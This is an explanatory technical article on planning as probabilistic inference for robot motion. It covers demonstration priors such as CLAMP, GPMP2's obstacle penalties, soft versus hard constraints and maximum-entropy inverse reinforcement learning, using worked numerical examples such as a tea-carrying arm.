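# Planning as inference with objectives learned from people

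## Trajectories, rewards and planning as Bayesian inference

Planning as inference is a family of methods in robotics, control theory and machine learning that treat choosing what to do as a probability problem. The designer writes down a probability model of whole courses of action, assumes that the task has gone well, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which courses of action are probable given that assumption. A doctor reasons in much the same way from a test result back to a disease. Designers can write the whole model by hand or fit part of it to recordings of people doing the task. If they use recordings, the planner's objective is inferred from people's behaviour instead of being written down.

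### The parts of a planning problem

Suppose a robot arm in a kitchen has to carry a full mug of tea from the counter to a tray, with a kettle between them. The *state* is everything relevant about one moment: the positions and speeds of the arm's joints and the locations of the mug and kettle. An *action* is the command the motors get for the next fraction of a second. The *dynamics* give the probability $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ of each possible next state, given the present state and action. They are deterministic if the same action in the same state always has the same result, and stochastic if the result can vary, for example because the mug sometimes slips in the gripper.

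A *trajectory*, written $\tau$, is a sequence of states and actions over time, and a *plan* is a trajectory chosen in advance. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state the arm might reach. If somebody moves the kettle halfway through, a policy still gives an action for the new state, whereas a fixed plan doesn't cover it.

A *reward* $r(s_t,a_t)$ is a numerical score for one step, and a trajectory's total reward is the sum over its steps. (Control engineers usually write costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) The arm might lose a little reward for every second it takes and a lot for every drop it spills. Ordinary planning means finding the trajectory with the highest total reward among those the dynamics allow.

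Those numbers are hard to choose, though. It isn't clear, for example, how many extra seconds are as bad as a spilled spoonful. Because of this difficulty, Rana, Mukadam and colleagues combined two older approaches in *Towards Robust Skill Generalization* (2017). Motion planning works well in new surroundings but needs a precise criterion for a good motion. Learning from demonstration gets that criterion from people but tends to fail when the surroundings change. Their method, CLAMP, joins the two through Bayes' rule.

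### Bayes' rule for trajectories

Let $c$ stand for the event that the present constraints hold: no collision, the right start, the goal reached. Then

$$p(\tau\mid c)=\frac{p(\tau)\,p(c\mid\tau)}{p(c)}.$$

The *prior* $p(\tau)$ is the probability of a trajectory before accounting for the current constraints. A prior fitted to people's recorded motions is a *demonstration prior*. The *feasibility likelihood* $p(c\mid\tau)$ is the probability that the constraints hold if the arm follows $\tau$. Their product, rescaled to sum to one, is the *posterior*.

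The word "likelihood" is odd here because the planned outcome has not happened yet, so nobody has observed any data. *Safe Planning for Black-Box Systems via MAP Inference with Truncated Diffusion Priors* (Liu, Sun and Zhang, 2026) scores each trajectory with a likelihood of $\exp(-E)$, where the energy $E$ grows as the trajectory violates safety or task requirements. The paper describes this likelihood as a compatibility factor and does not claim that it models how data arise.

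Suppose that the people who taught the arm mostly moved the mug in a straight line, and that today the kettle is in the way. With three candidate routes and invented numbers:

| Route | Demonstration prior | Feasibility likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.016 |
| Left of the kettle | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 | 0.738 |
| Right of the kettle | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.246 |

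A planner can use the last column in three ways. It can choose the most probable trajectory, called the mode or the maximum a posteriori (*MAP*) trajectory, which here is the route to the left. It can draw a sample, in which case the arm goes left about three times in four, right about one time in four, and straight into the kettle about once in sixty. Or it can average the trajectories, weighted by probability, but this can cause a collision. If the two detours pass 20 centimetres to either side of the kettle's centre, the average path passes about 10 centimetres to the left of it, and the mug hits the kettle.

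The mode can be found without computing the denominator $p(c)$, because $p(c)$ is the same for every trajectory. This helps because, as Liu and colleagues note, $p(c)$ has no closed formula in many engineering problems. Real arms move continuously, so the table's entries become probability densities and the MAP trajectory is the one with the highest density. CLAMP computes that trajectory. *Motion Planning Diffusion* (2024) describes a planner that instead draws samples, to keep several different ways of doing the task available.

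A toy problem in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) shows what a single plan leaves out. Four blocks stand in a tower on a ring of four positions, and the task is to rebuild the tower on the opposite side in eight steps, moving one block at a time. The posterior correctly gives equal probability to moving the first block left or right, since the two directions are mirror images. A planner that must choose one best move has to break the tie at random, and the resulting plan doesn't show that there was a tie.

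### Control as inference

In the mug example the prior came from people. The best-known version of planning as inference has no people in it and starts from a reward. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds to each time step a yes-or-no variable $\mathcal{O}_t$, which equals 1 if the step is "optimal", and defines its probability as

$$p(\mathcal{O}_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)=\exp\big(r(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

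A step with reward 0 is then optimal with probability 1, a step with reward −1 with probability 0.37, and a step with reward −5 with probability below 0.01. Positive rewards would give probabilities above 1, so the definition needs rewards of zero or less. This is a minor restriction, because if rewards have a ceiling, subtracting it from every reward leaves the problem unchanged.

Levine grants that the definition can look arbitrary. Its justification is the posterior that follows from it. Suppose every step was optimal, and start with no preference among actions. The exponentials multiply, so the rewards in their exponents add:

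$$p(\tau\mid\mathcal{O}_{1:T}=1)\;\propto\;\Big[p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]\exp\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

The term in brackets is the probability of the trajectory under the dynamics, and the remaining factor is the exponential of its total reward. Writing a control problem this way and solving it by conditioning on success is called *control as inference*.

When the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the bracket equals 1 for every trajectory the dynamics allow and 0 for every other. The probability of an allowed trajectory then depends only on its total reward. Because the exponential function is increasing, the trajectory with the highest total reward is also the most probable, so the MAP trajectory is the ordinary best plan. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) proves the same equality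 by a different route and shows that it does not hold in general when the dynamics are stochastic. In that case, conditioning on success amounts to assuming that random transitions will turn out favourably, and a planner built on Levine's basic model can become risk-seeking.

If two allowed trajectories have total rewards of −2 and −5, the better one is $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable. Levine also gives a version that divides every reward by a *temperature* $\alpha$. The ratio drops to 2.7 at $\alpha=3$ and rises to about 400 at $\alpha=0.5$. A planner that samples trajectories will behave very differently at the two settings, but one that takes the mode will pick the same trajectory at both. A policy computed from the whole posterior maximises expected reward plus an entropy term, which is a bonus for spreading its choices over many actions. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning,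 which infers rewards from observed behaviour, builds on this kind of policy.

In his tutorial, which collects older work, Levine traces the idea to Rudolf Kalman in 1960. In *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, Attias (2003) treated actions as hidden variables and computed their posterior given that the goal is reached within a set number of steps. Marc Toussaint adapted message-passing algorithms from probabilistic modelling to planning. Emanuel Todorov identified a class of control problems that Kappen and colleagues then solved as pure inference. In these problems, the optimal behaviour is the system's uncontrolled behaviour multiplied by the exponential of the negative cost, then rescaled.

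In Kappen and colleagues' formulation, "uncontrolled behaviour" can be almost any step-by-step random process that gives zero probability to physically impossible moves. It could be a robot drifting under random noise or a model of what a person would do.

### Where the objective sits

In Levine's model, the dynamics form the prior and the objective enters as a likelihood. *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a recent review, also treats rewards as likelihood factors. Planners that learn from demonstrations usually reverse these roles. In CLAMP, for example, the prior "encodes optimality" and the likelihood "characterizes feasibility". Rana and colleagues built CLAMP on earlier planners that already had this kind of prior, but it was preset to favour low acceleration. CLAMP instead learns its prior from people's demonstrations.

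A person takes hold of the arm and guides it through a task several times; the skills in the experiments were opening a box, opening a drawer and picking up an object. From the recordings the method estimates a mean path $\mu$ and a covariance $K$, which captures how much the demonstrations varied at each moment and how their variations hung together. Leaving out an extra smoothness term, the MAP trajectory is the one that minimises

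$$\tfrac12\lVert\tau-\mu\rVert^2_{K}+\tfrac12\lVert h(\tau;c)\rVert^2_{\Sigma}.$$

The left-hand term penalises departures from the mean path, more heavily where the demonstrators agreed. In the other term, $h$ measures how badly the trajectory violates the current task's constraints, and $\Sigma$ sets how much violation is tolerated.

*Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (2018) applies the same arrangement to driving. The prior is a model trained on expert driving, which generates plausible manoeuvres with no particular destination. A goal likelihood, supplied only when the car has a destination, selects the manoeuvres that lead there. The planner maximises the sum of the log prior and the log likelihood. Liu and colleagues note that this split is practical because engineers can rewrite the likelihood when safety requirements change, without changing the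 trained prior.

So one tradition puts what is wanted into the likelihood and the other puts it into the prior. For the MAP trajectory the choice of label makes no difference. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and a sum comes out the same in either order:

$$\log p(\tau\mid c)=\log p(\tau)+\log p(c\mid\tau)+\text{constant}.$$

We can use Levine's vocabulary, calling $\log p(\tau)$ a reward and the other term a constraint, without changing the best trajectory. Levine similarly notes that any prior preference among actions can go into the reward without loss of generality. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, reach the same correspondence from active inference, a theory of perception and action that writes an agent's goals as a probability distribution over what it will observe. The logarithm of that distribution is a utility function in the ordinary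 sense.

Some planners split the objective into several factors. *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* (Conkey and Hermans, 2020) keeps a prior over trajectories and puts both running costs and a probability distribution over goal states into the likelihood. If the goal distribution is Gaussian and the dynamics are deterministic, maximizing its logarithm means minimizing a familiar cost, the weighted squared distance from the final state to the goal.

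Weights, however, do move the optimum. The formula in *Motion Planning Diffusion* raises the prior to an adjustable power. In the mug example, the straight route is twice as probable as the left-hand one under the prior, but 90 times less likely to be feasible. Raising the prior to the seventh power increases the straight route's advantage from 2 to 128, which is more than 90, so the MAP trajectory now runs through the kettle. CLAMP has a parameter for the same trade-off between avoiding collisions and staying close to the demonstrations.

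A person who writes down a reward can check it against what they meant. If the reward is instead a log-probability fitted to demonstrations, it measures how common a motion was. It also measures how good the motion was only if people make good motions more often than bad ones, for reasons that still apply when the robot acts.

### Over-optimisation and misspecification

A *learned reward* is a score estimated from people's behaviour, whichever factor it appears in, and the *true objective* is what those people want. The two can differ in ways that need different remedies.

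*Over-optimisation* occurs when searching harder for trajectories with a high learned reward makes the true objective fall. Suppose the people who carried the mug slowly also spilled less, so the learned reward is higher for slower carrying. A planner that compares ten trajectories chooses a careful one and delivers the tea without spilling any. If it compares ten million, it finds one that takes an hour to cross the counter, which scores higher than anything a person demonstrated but delivers the tea cold. The learned reward was a fair guide within the range of speeds that people used, but the planner searched far outside that range. A few human judgments of very slow carrying would correct the problem.

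*Misspecification* means that the assumed link between behaviour and objective is wrong, so that even unlimited data can yield the wrong objective. *Learning Generalizable Robot Skills from Demonstrations in Cluttered Environments* (Rana, Mukadam and colleagues, 2018) describes a real case in which a person guided a robot arm to move a cube from a bowl on the right to one of three bowls on the left. The intended motion was a straight line, but the demonstrated path bent round a drawer that stood in the way. CLAMP assumes that demonstrations are free of outside influences and therefore learns the bend as part of the skill. Even with the drawer removed, the prior still favours the detour. The error appears without a hard search because the mean path is itself bent, and more demonstrations past the same drawer would only make the planner more certain of the bend.

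Their remedy is to give each recorded point a weight, which is 1 in open space and falls towards zero close to an obstacle. The stretch beside the drawer therefore has little effect on the fitted prior. This introduces a new assumption, that an obstacle affects people's movements only within a set distance.

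## What the most probable feasible trajectory maximises

Maximising a posterior probability is the same as minimising a sum of costs, so a planner that returns the MAP trajectory has an objective even if nobody wrote one down. In CLAMP, each of these costs comes from a step of the method.

### From recordings to a Gaussian prior

*Skill Generalization via Inference-based Planning*, a short workshop version of the work by Rana, Mukadam and colleagues, reports six demonstrations of opening a box, recorded at 100 gripper positions per second. Because people's speed varies between demonstrations, the researchers first stretched and compressed the recordings in time until corresponding moments lined up. They then fitted a smooth curve to each recording and took its slope to get the velocity. The state $x_i$ at time step $i$ therefore consists of six numbers, three for position and three for velocity.

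The next step is to fit a rule that predicts each state from the one before:

$$x_{i+1}=\Phi_i x_i+u_i+w_i,\qquad w_i\sim\mathcal N(0,Q_i).$$

The matrix $\Phi_i$ and the offset $u_i$ give the prediction, and $w_i$ is random noise with covariance $Q_i$. Suppose that in three demonstrations the gripper is 10, 14 and 18 cm to the left of the box at one moment, and 5, 7 and 9 cm to the left a moment later. The rule "halve the distance" ($\Phi=0.5$, $u=0$) fits all three. Rana and colleagues found the coefficients by ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large entries of $\Phi_i$. The remaining errors determine $Q_i$.

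Running the rule forward from the average starting state gives the mean path $\mu$, and running it from the spread of starting states gives the covariance $K$. In one dimension, a variance of $v$ at one step becomes $\Phi^2v+Q$ at the next. If the gripper's position has a standard deviation of 4 cm (a variance of 16), $\Phi$ is 0.5 and the noise variance is 1, the next variance is 5 and the standard deviation shrinks to about 2.2 cm. So the prior narrows wherever the demonstrations converge. For the box, the prior was wide while the gripper approached and narrow while the gripper slid the lid.

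Six demonstrations are few for such a fit. Each coordinate of the next state has seven coefficients, six for the current state and one offset, so an ordinary regression could generally fit all six data points exactly. $Q_i$ would then be zero, and once the start was fixed, the learned prior would allow no departure from the predicted path. The ridge penalty prevents this, but it also makes the flexibility of the learned motion depend partly on the size of the penalty, not only on how much the person varied.

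### The full objective

The learned prior describes the path of the gripper, but the motors need joint angles, and many arrangements of the joints put the gripper in the same place. Rana and colleagues therefore multiplied the learned prior by a second, hand-written one that favours smooth joint motion. The likelihood adds a factor for the start state, with a tiny covariance so that any other start is extremely improbable, and an obstacle factor for each later time step. All of these are exponentials of negative squares, so taking the negative logarithm of their product leaves a sum of squares:

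$$\tau^*=\arg\min_\tau\Big\{\tfrac12\lVert\tau-\mu_\tau\rVert^2_{K_\tau}+\tfrac12\lVert C(\tau)-\mu_x\rVert^2_{K_x}+\tfrac12\lVert h(\tau;c)\rVert^2_{\Sigma}\Big\}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory in joint angles and $C(\tau)$ is the resulting gripper path. The notation $\lVert v\rVert^2_K$ means $v^\top K^{-1}v$, a squared length in which directions with a large variance count for less.

The first term penalises jerky joint motion. The second penalises covariance-weighted distance from the demonstrated mean. If we ignore correlations, it divides each deviation by the standard deviation at that moment, squares the result and halves it. The penalty for a 5 cm deviation is then 0.5 where the demonstrations have a standard deviation of 5 cm, and 12.5 where it is 1 cm.

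The objective also depends on correlations between positions at different moments. If the person's paths differed mainly by shifting as a whole, it penalises a shifted path lightly and a sudden sidestep heavily. Koert, Maeda and colleagues, in *Demonstration Based Trajectory Optimization for Generalizable Robot Motions* (2016), found a side effect of this when their planner redrew a handwritten letter "a" around an obstacle. Early and late parts of the demonstrated strokes were strongly correlated, so a detour near the beginning altered the stroke all the way to its end. They confined the change to the area near the obstacle by optimising within a sliding window one fifth as long as the trajectory.

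The third term contains the constraint costs. For obstacles, CLAMP uses a technique from GPMP2, a planner that Dong, Mukadam and colleagues introduced a year earlier in *Motion Planning as Probabilistic Inference using Gaussian Processes and Factor Graphs* (2016). GPMP2 covers the robot's body with imaginary spheres. A sphere whose surface is a distance $d$ from the nearest obstacle incurs no penalty if $d$ exceeds a chosen safety distance $\epsilon$. Otherwise, its shortfall, $\epsilon-d$, enters the objective squared and divided by $\sigma_{obs}^2$, so a small $\sigma_{obs}$ makes the penalty large.

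Because $C$ and $h$ are nonlinear, the planner works iteratively. It replaces them with linear approximations around its current trajectory, solves the resulting linear least-squares problem, moves to the solution and repeats. Each cost involves at most two neighbouring time steps, so the work grows in proportion to the number of time steps. The procedure finds a trajectory that is better than nearby ones but may not be the best overall. Dong and colleagues attributed every GPMP2 failure in their benchmark to such local optima, where the planner had settled on an infeasible path.

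The planner finds a smooth path close to the demonstrated mean that nearly meets the listed constraints. No term in the sum measures whether the box opens. The lid slides because the demonstrated gripper path happened to slide it.

### A prior that asks only for smoothness

GPMP2 has the same structure, but its preset prior penalises only acceleration, so the second term is missing. This suits problems in which the arm only has to move between two postures without hitting anything. In tests by Dong and colleagues, its faster variant solved 95.8% of 24 problems on one arm and 94.4% of 90 on another.

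A planner needs more than a smoothness objective when the shape of the motion matters. In *Guiding Trajectory Optimization by Demonstrated Distributions* (2017), Osa, Ghalamzan and colleagues had a robot unwind a rope from a can, which requires looping around the can. A person demonstrated the motion eight times without obstacles, and the researchers then added obstacles. Their planner, which penalises distance from the demonstrated mean much as CLAMP does, freed the rope. CHOMP, which optimises smoothness and collision avoidance, left the rope partly tangled in one scene and knocked the can over in the other. The test covered only two scenes, but these failures are what we would expect from CHOMP because its objective contains no information about the loop.

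### How much violation the planner accepts

The obstacle term is a cost like the others, so the planner trades it against them. Suppose the demonstrated path passes on average 30 cm from a spot where somebody has now put a hot pan, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the arm has to stay 40 cm away. Call the clearance $x$ and leave aside smoothness and the rest of the trajectory. The planner minimises

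$$\frac{(x-30)^2}{2\sigma_d^2}+\frac{\max(0,\,40-x)^2}{2\sigma_p^2},$$

where $\sigma_d$ is the spread (standard deviation) of the demonstrations and $\sigma_p$ is the width of the penalty, which corresponds to $\sigma_{obs}$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x^*=30+10\,\frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_d^2+\sigma_p^2}.$$

| Demonstration spread (cm) | Penalty width (cm) | MAP clearance (cm) | Shortfall (cm) |
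|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 35.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 39.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 35.0 | 5.0 |

Narrowing the penalty from 5 to 1 nearly removes the shortfall. If the person then repeats the motion more uniformly, reducing the spread to 1 cm, the full 5 cm shortfall returns, even though the pan and the penalty are unchanged.

Rana and colleagues set $\sigma_{obs}$ by hand and note that a suitable value depends on the size of the robot, the desired clearance and the environment. Because only the ratio of the two widths matters in the formula, a suitable value also depends on how consistent the demonstrations were. A value that is safe for one skill may therefore be unsafe for another that the teacher performed more precisely. In GPMP2, whose prior has a fixed width, a simulated arm reached into a shelf without touching it when $\sigma_{obs}$ was 0.005 but hit the shelf when it was 0.05.

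The clearance never quite reaches 40 cm in the example. The quadratic penalty is flat at that point, so a small step back towards the demonstrated path adds almost nothing to the penalty and still reduces the first term. An engineer can compensate by entering a larger distance than the arm needs. With a penalty width of 1, entering 40.4 cm is enough when the spread is 5, but a spread of 1 requires 50 cm. Dong and colleagues recommend a safety distance of about double the smallest clearance the scene allows, which is 80 cm here. The arm would then keep 55 cm away in the uniform case and 78 cm in the varied one. Both distances are safe, but the detours are much longer than necessary.

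A penalty that grows linearly behaves differently. Koert and colleagues look for a whole distribution of trajectories, $p$, and maximise its average reward minus $B$ times its KL divergence from the distribution of demonstrations, $d$. (KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another.) Their reward $R$ falls in direct proportion to the shortfall. If we set the old and new distributions in their update rule equal, we get the distribution at which the optimisation stops:

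$$p(\tau)\propto d(\tau)\,\exp\!\big(R(\tau)/B\big).$$

This is again a demonstration prior times a likelihood, although their software only approximates the product with a Gaussian. In the pan example, the product's peak lies at $30+\sigma_d^2/B$ until it reaches 40, and then stays there. A linear penalty can therefore give the full clearance if it is steep enough. With a spread of 5, any $B$ up to 2.5 is small enough. With a spread of 1, $B$ must be no larger than 0.1, so the more uniform demonstrations need a penalty 25 times as steep.

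### Spread as a sign of preference

Penalising deviations more where demonstrations agree makes sense if people vary their movements only when the variation doesn't matter. Osa and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and treat low variance as a sign of a strong preference and high variance as a sign of a weak one. They also apply it to obstacle avoidance by making the planner's safety margin proportional to the variance of the demonstrations, so reducing the spread from 5 cm to 1 cm makes the margin 25 times smaller. They do this intentionally, because large deviations in a critical phase can ruin the task, but it means that the robot passes closest to obstacles where the demonstrations were most alike.

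The skills in these experiments fit the assumption fairly well. A lid slides in only one direction and a drawer has to come straight out, and the demonstrations varied least in those phases. In the rope task, they varied little during the loop and more at the end, where the exact motion was unimportant. But people can also be consistent out of habit, or because a crowded table leaves only one route. The covariance is small in those cases too, so the planner keeps less clearance from obstacles in order to preserve a feature of the motion that doesn't matter to anyone.

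Osa and colleagues also offer an alternative to setting the obstacle weight by hand. In simulation, they recorded four demonstrations of avoiding obstacles and searched for the weights that let the planner reproduce them most closely, so the balance between safety and fidelity also came from people. But on the real robot, they chose the weights by hand.

### The robot tests

Rana and colleagues tested CLAMP's three skills on a six-joint arm. They show planned motions for the box and the drawer from three starting positions, with and without an obstacle that was absent during the demonstrations. The path toward the box or drawer bent around the obstacle, while the sliding or pulling motion hardly changed. They report that the robot carried out the skill in all cases. They show the learned prior for picking but no planned paths.

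This is small-scale evidence that the method can work. The paper gives no success rate over repeated trials and no comparison with another planner, and the authors call the results preliminary. Koert and colleagues ran a similar test. A person showed the robot how to deliver a ball to three of five boxes, three times each, and the robot then delivered it around a new obstacle, including to boxes the person had never used. Their planner checked only the gripper for collisions, not the rest of the arm.

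Rana and colleagues describe one failure case, in which an obstacle directly in front of the box or drawer prevents the robot from making the required sliding or pulling motion. The planner still returns a trajectory, because a sum of squares has a minimum even when the best compromise is bad. They suggest computing the trajectory's probability under the learned prior before the robot moves and treating a low value as a warning.

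In the pan example, the arm comes 5 cm too close to the pan in both of the following cases, but this check would catch only one. When the spread and the penalty width are both 1 cm, the chosen clearance is five standard deviations from the demonstrated mean and its density is about four millionths of the maximum, so the check would flag it. When both are 5 cm, the clearance is one standard deviation from the mean and its density is 61% of the maximum, so the check would miss it. The check detects departures from the demonstrations, so a planner also needs a separate check of the constraints.

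### Demonstrations in clutter

Obstacles present during the demonstrations can distort the covariance as well as the mean path. In the follow-up to CLAMP, Rana and colleagues recorded people guiding an arm to a bowl among three obstacles. A prior fitted in the ordinary way still produced a detour after the researchers had moved or removed the obstacles. The weighting described earlier, which discounts points near obstacles, brought the mean path closer to the intended straight line.

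The weighting parameters were chosen by trial, with a danger zone of 30 cm around each obstacle and a decay width of 1 cm. These values give a weight of 0.61 at 29 cm, 0.14 at 28 cm and about 0.01 at 27 cm, so the method in effect discards everything within 27 cm of an obstacle.

In the placing task described earlier, the first three demonstrations all had to go over a large obstacle. The prior fitted to them was both bent and tightly constrained, so a planner would have treated the detour as a strong preference. Weighting did not help yet, because there were no cleaner data to replace the discounted points. After three more demonstrations on a clear table, the weighted prior had adapted to the intended motion, while the unweighted one still reflected the obstacle.

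### Hard constraints

A planner can also minimise only the prior terms over trajectories that satisfy the constraints, instead of trading the prior terms against constraint violations. The feasibility likelihood is then 1 for a feasible trajectory and 0 for any other. In the pan example, the MAP clearance becomes 40 cm, whatever the spread of the demonstrations.

According to *Continuous-Time Gaussian Process Motion Planning via Probabilistic Inference* (2017), the longer journal account of GPMP2, the planner's unconstrained least-squares method offers "no way to enforce direct equality or inequality constraints". The paper also reports that narrow penalties caused no trouble in its evaluations. On 198 problems, GPMP2 solved about 79%, while TrajOpt, which places hard constraints on obstacles, solved 69% or 78% depending on how finely it divided the trajectory. GPMP2 was also faster, so soft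 constraints seemed a reasonable choice at the time. *Differentiable Gaussian Process Motion Planning* (2019), a trainable version of GPMP2, kept soft constraints and handled speed limits with a very narrow penalty.

However, planning becomes numerically harder as the penalty narrows. In *Constrained Gaussian Process Motion Planning via Stein Variational Newton Inference*, Li, Pompetzki and colleagues (2025) planned for a simulated unicycle, which can roll forwards but not slide sideways. Two planners that expressed this rule as a large squared penalty were stable only with update steps thousands of times smaller than those of their constrained method. After 22,000 steps, the penalty-based planners still violated the rule noticeably.

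The same researchers ran 350 grasping problems on a simulated arm. Their method solved 98.6%, against 70.0% for a penalty-based planner of the GPMP family and 59.7% for CHOMP. Its hard constraints clearly improved precision, with errors on the task constraints at least a thousand times smaller than the other planners'. It is less clear that they raised the success rate. All three planners penalised collisions rather than forbidding them, and when Li and colleagues turned the joint limits in their own method back into soft penalties, it still solved 98.3% and took less than half the time. A large part of the gap in success rates came from a scene in which the arm starts beneath a table, where the other two planners each solved 2% of the problems. Li and colleagues attribute those failures to local optima, which their method escapes by improving 30 candidate trajectories together.

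Some constraints are easier than others to make hard, meaning strictly enforced, because of their form. A planner can easily enforce a joint limit by working with an unbounded number and passing it through a function whose output always lies within the limit. *A Unifying Variational Framework for Gaussian Process Motion Planning* (2023) enforces joint limits this way but leaves collision avoidance soft, because obstacles have no similarly convenient formula. *Handling Constrained Optimization in Factor Graphs for Autonomous Navigation* (2022) builds equality and inequality constraints into a factor graph, the structure that GPMP2 and CLAMP use to organise their costs.

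Planners that work by sampling have a different difficulty. *Model-Based Diffusion Optimal Control for Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (2026) points out that most random candidates in a crowded space violate some constraint, so a hard likelihood gives them zero weight and the planner gets no indication of which way to improve. One remedy is to move each candidate to a nearby feasible one. *Self-Supervised Path Planning in Unstructured Environments via Global-Guided Differentiable Hard Constraint Projection* (2026) does this with a correction step of at most 50 iterations and reports success in 88.75% of its tests, against 82.35% for a conventional constrained optimiser. Soft terms are also still in use. *ConFlow* (2026) generates motions with a learned model and can add a weighted term that steers them away from collisions during generation.

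Making CLAMP's constraints hard would not solve the problem of the blocked drawer. The listed constraints are the start state and the obstacles, and opening the drawer is only implicit in the prior. A planner with hard obstacle constraints would return a path that touches nothing and leaves the drawer shut. To prevent this, the engineer has to add the task's requirements as constraints too.

Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, learn such constraints from the demonstrations. They assume that each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it without breaking a constraint. Using the mathematical conditions for a local optimum, they find where a demonstration reached an unknown constraint. From those points they estimate the constraint and their uncertainty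 about it, then plan motions that stay safe with a specified probability.

*Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) enforces learned distance limits as hard inequalities. The limits hold only for the trajectory that the planner computes with its model of how things move, and small prediction errors can add up to a violation when the robot acts. The method therefore surrounds the planned path with a tube that allows for these errors.

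## How demonstrations become an objective

A planner with a demonstration prior treats the logarithm of a probability as a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) justifies this under certain assumptions about the people who gave the demonstrations, including that the model correctly represents what those people were able to do.

### Matching what people did on average

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to learn what taxi drivers in Pittsburgh care about when they choose a route. They describe each route by numerical *features*, such as its miles of motorway, miles of local road and number of hard left turns. The reward of a route is a weighted sum of its features, $R(\tau)=\theta^\top f(\tau)$, and the problem is to find the weights $\theta$ from the routes the drivers took.

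Their first requirement is that the model's routes have the same average features as the drivers' routes. If the drivers averaged three miles of motorway per trip, the model must too. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had explained in 2004 that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the average reward depends only on the average features. A model that matches the drivers' averages therefore gets the same average reward as they do, whatever weights they had in mind.

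Many distributions meet this requirement. An average of three miles of motorway could come from three miles on every trip, or from six miles on half the trips and none on the others. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow and so adds no preference beyond those the features imply.

To find it, we maximise $-\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau)$ under two conditions. The probabilities must sum to one, and the expected features $\sum_\tau p(\tau)f(\tau)$ must equal the demonstrators' average, $\tilde f$. With a Lagrange multiplier for each condition, $\lambda$ for the first and $\theta$ for the second, setting the derivative with respect to each $p(\tau)$ to zero gives

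$$-\log p(\tau)-1+\lambda+\theta^\top f(\tau)=0,$$

and therefore

$$p(\tau)=\frac{\exp\big(\theta^\top f(\tau)\big)}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\tau'}\exp\big(\theta^\top f(\tau')\big).$$

Levine's model uses the exponential of the reward by definition. Here the same form follows from maximising entropy subject to matching averages, and the multipliers $\theta$ are the reward weights. The derivation holds for deterministic dynamics; random transitions require a variant based on causal entropy.

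We still need the values of $\theta$. The log-probability of one demonstration is $\theta^\top f(\tau)-\log Z(\theta)$, and the derivative of $\log Z$ is the model's expected features. The average log-likelihood $L$ of the demonstrations therefore has the gradient

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_\tau p(\tau)f(\tau),$$

which is the demonstrated features minus the expected features. If the drivers used more motorway than the model predicts, the weight on motorway goes up.

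Suppose there are only two routes, A and B, and people take A 80% of the time. Let the single feature be 1 for A and 0 for B. At $\theta=0$ the model takes A half the time, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the weight $\theta$ rises. At $\theta=1$ the model takes A 73% of the time and the gradient is 0.07. The gradient reaches zero at $\theta=\ln 4\approx1.39$, where the model also takes A 80% of the time. The log-likelihood is concave, so this procedure can't get stuck on a lower peak.

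Because a city has too many routes to list, Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected features in two sweeps over the road network. A backward sweep from the destination adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from each road segment, which gives the probability of each turn. A forward sweep from the start then uses those probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each segment under the model.

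Their data covered more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 drivers over 12 weeks, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403, comparing each actual route with the model's most probable one. On average, the two shared 78.8% of their distance. The figure was 72.4% for the fastest route and 77.7% for the best alternative method of inferring rewards. Most of the improvement over the fastest route therefore came from learning rewards from the drivers, with only about one percentage point due to this particular method.

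### The fitted density as a reward

Taking the logarithm of the fitted distribution gives $\log p(\tau)=R(\tau)-\log Z$. The second term is the same for every trajectory, so the log of the prior is the learned reward up to a constant. The MAP planner therefore solves

$$\tau^*=\arg\max_\tau\;\big[R(\tau)+\log p(c\mid\tau)\big].$$

In the two-route example, if A is passable with probability 0.2 and B certainly is, the planner picks B. A's reward is higher by $\ln 4=1.39$, but the feasibility term lowers A's total by $\ln 5=1.61$. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same answer, 0.16 for A against 0.20 for B. The planner switches to B when the chance that A is passable drops below one in four.

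That threshold depends on both how much people cared and how consistently they chose. These models usually multiply the reward by a rationality coefficient $\beta$, which measures how reliably people pick the better option. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, follow common practice and absorb $\beta$ into the reward. Suppose a second group of people likes A exactly as much as the first but has twice the $\beta$. Their odds in favour of A are 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, and a planner fitted to their choices still chooses A when it is passable only one time in five.

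We can also treat CLAMP's Gaussian prior as a maximum-entropy model, because a Gaussian is the maximum-entropy distribution for a given mean and covariance. The model's features are the positions and velocities along the path and their pairwise products. Its learned reward is the negative of the covariance-weighted distance from the mean path.

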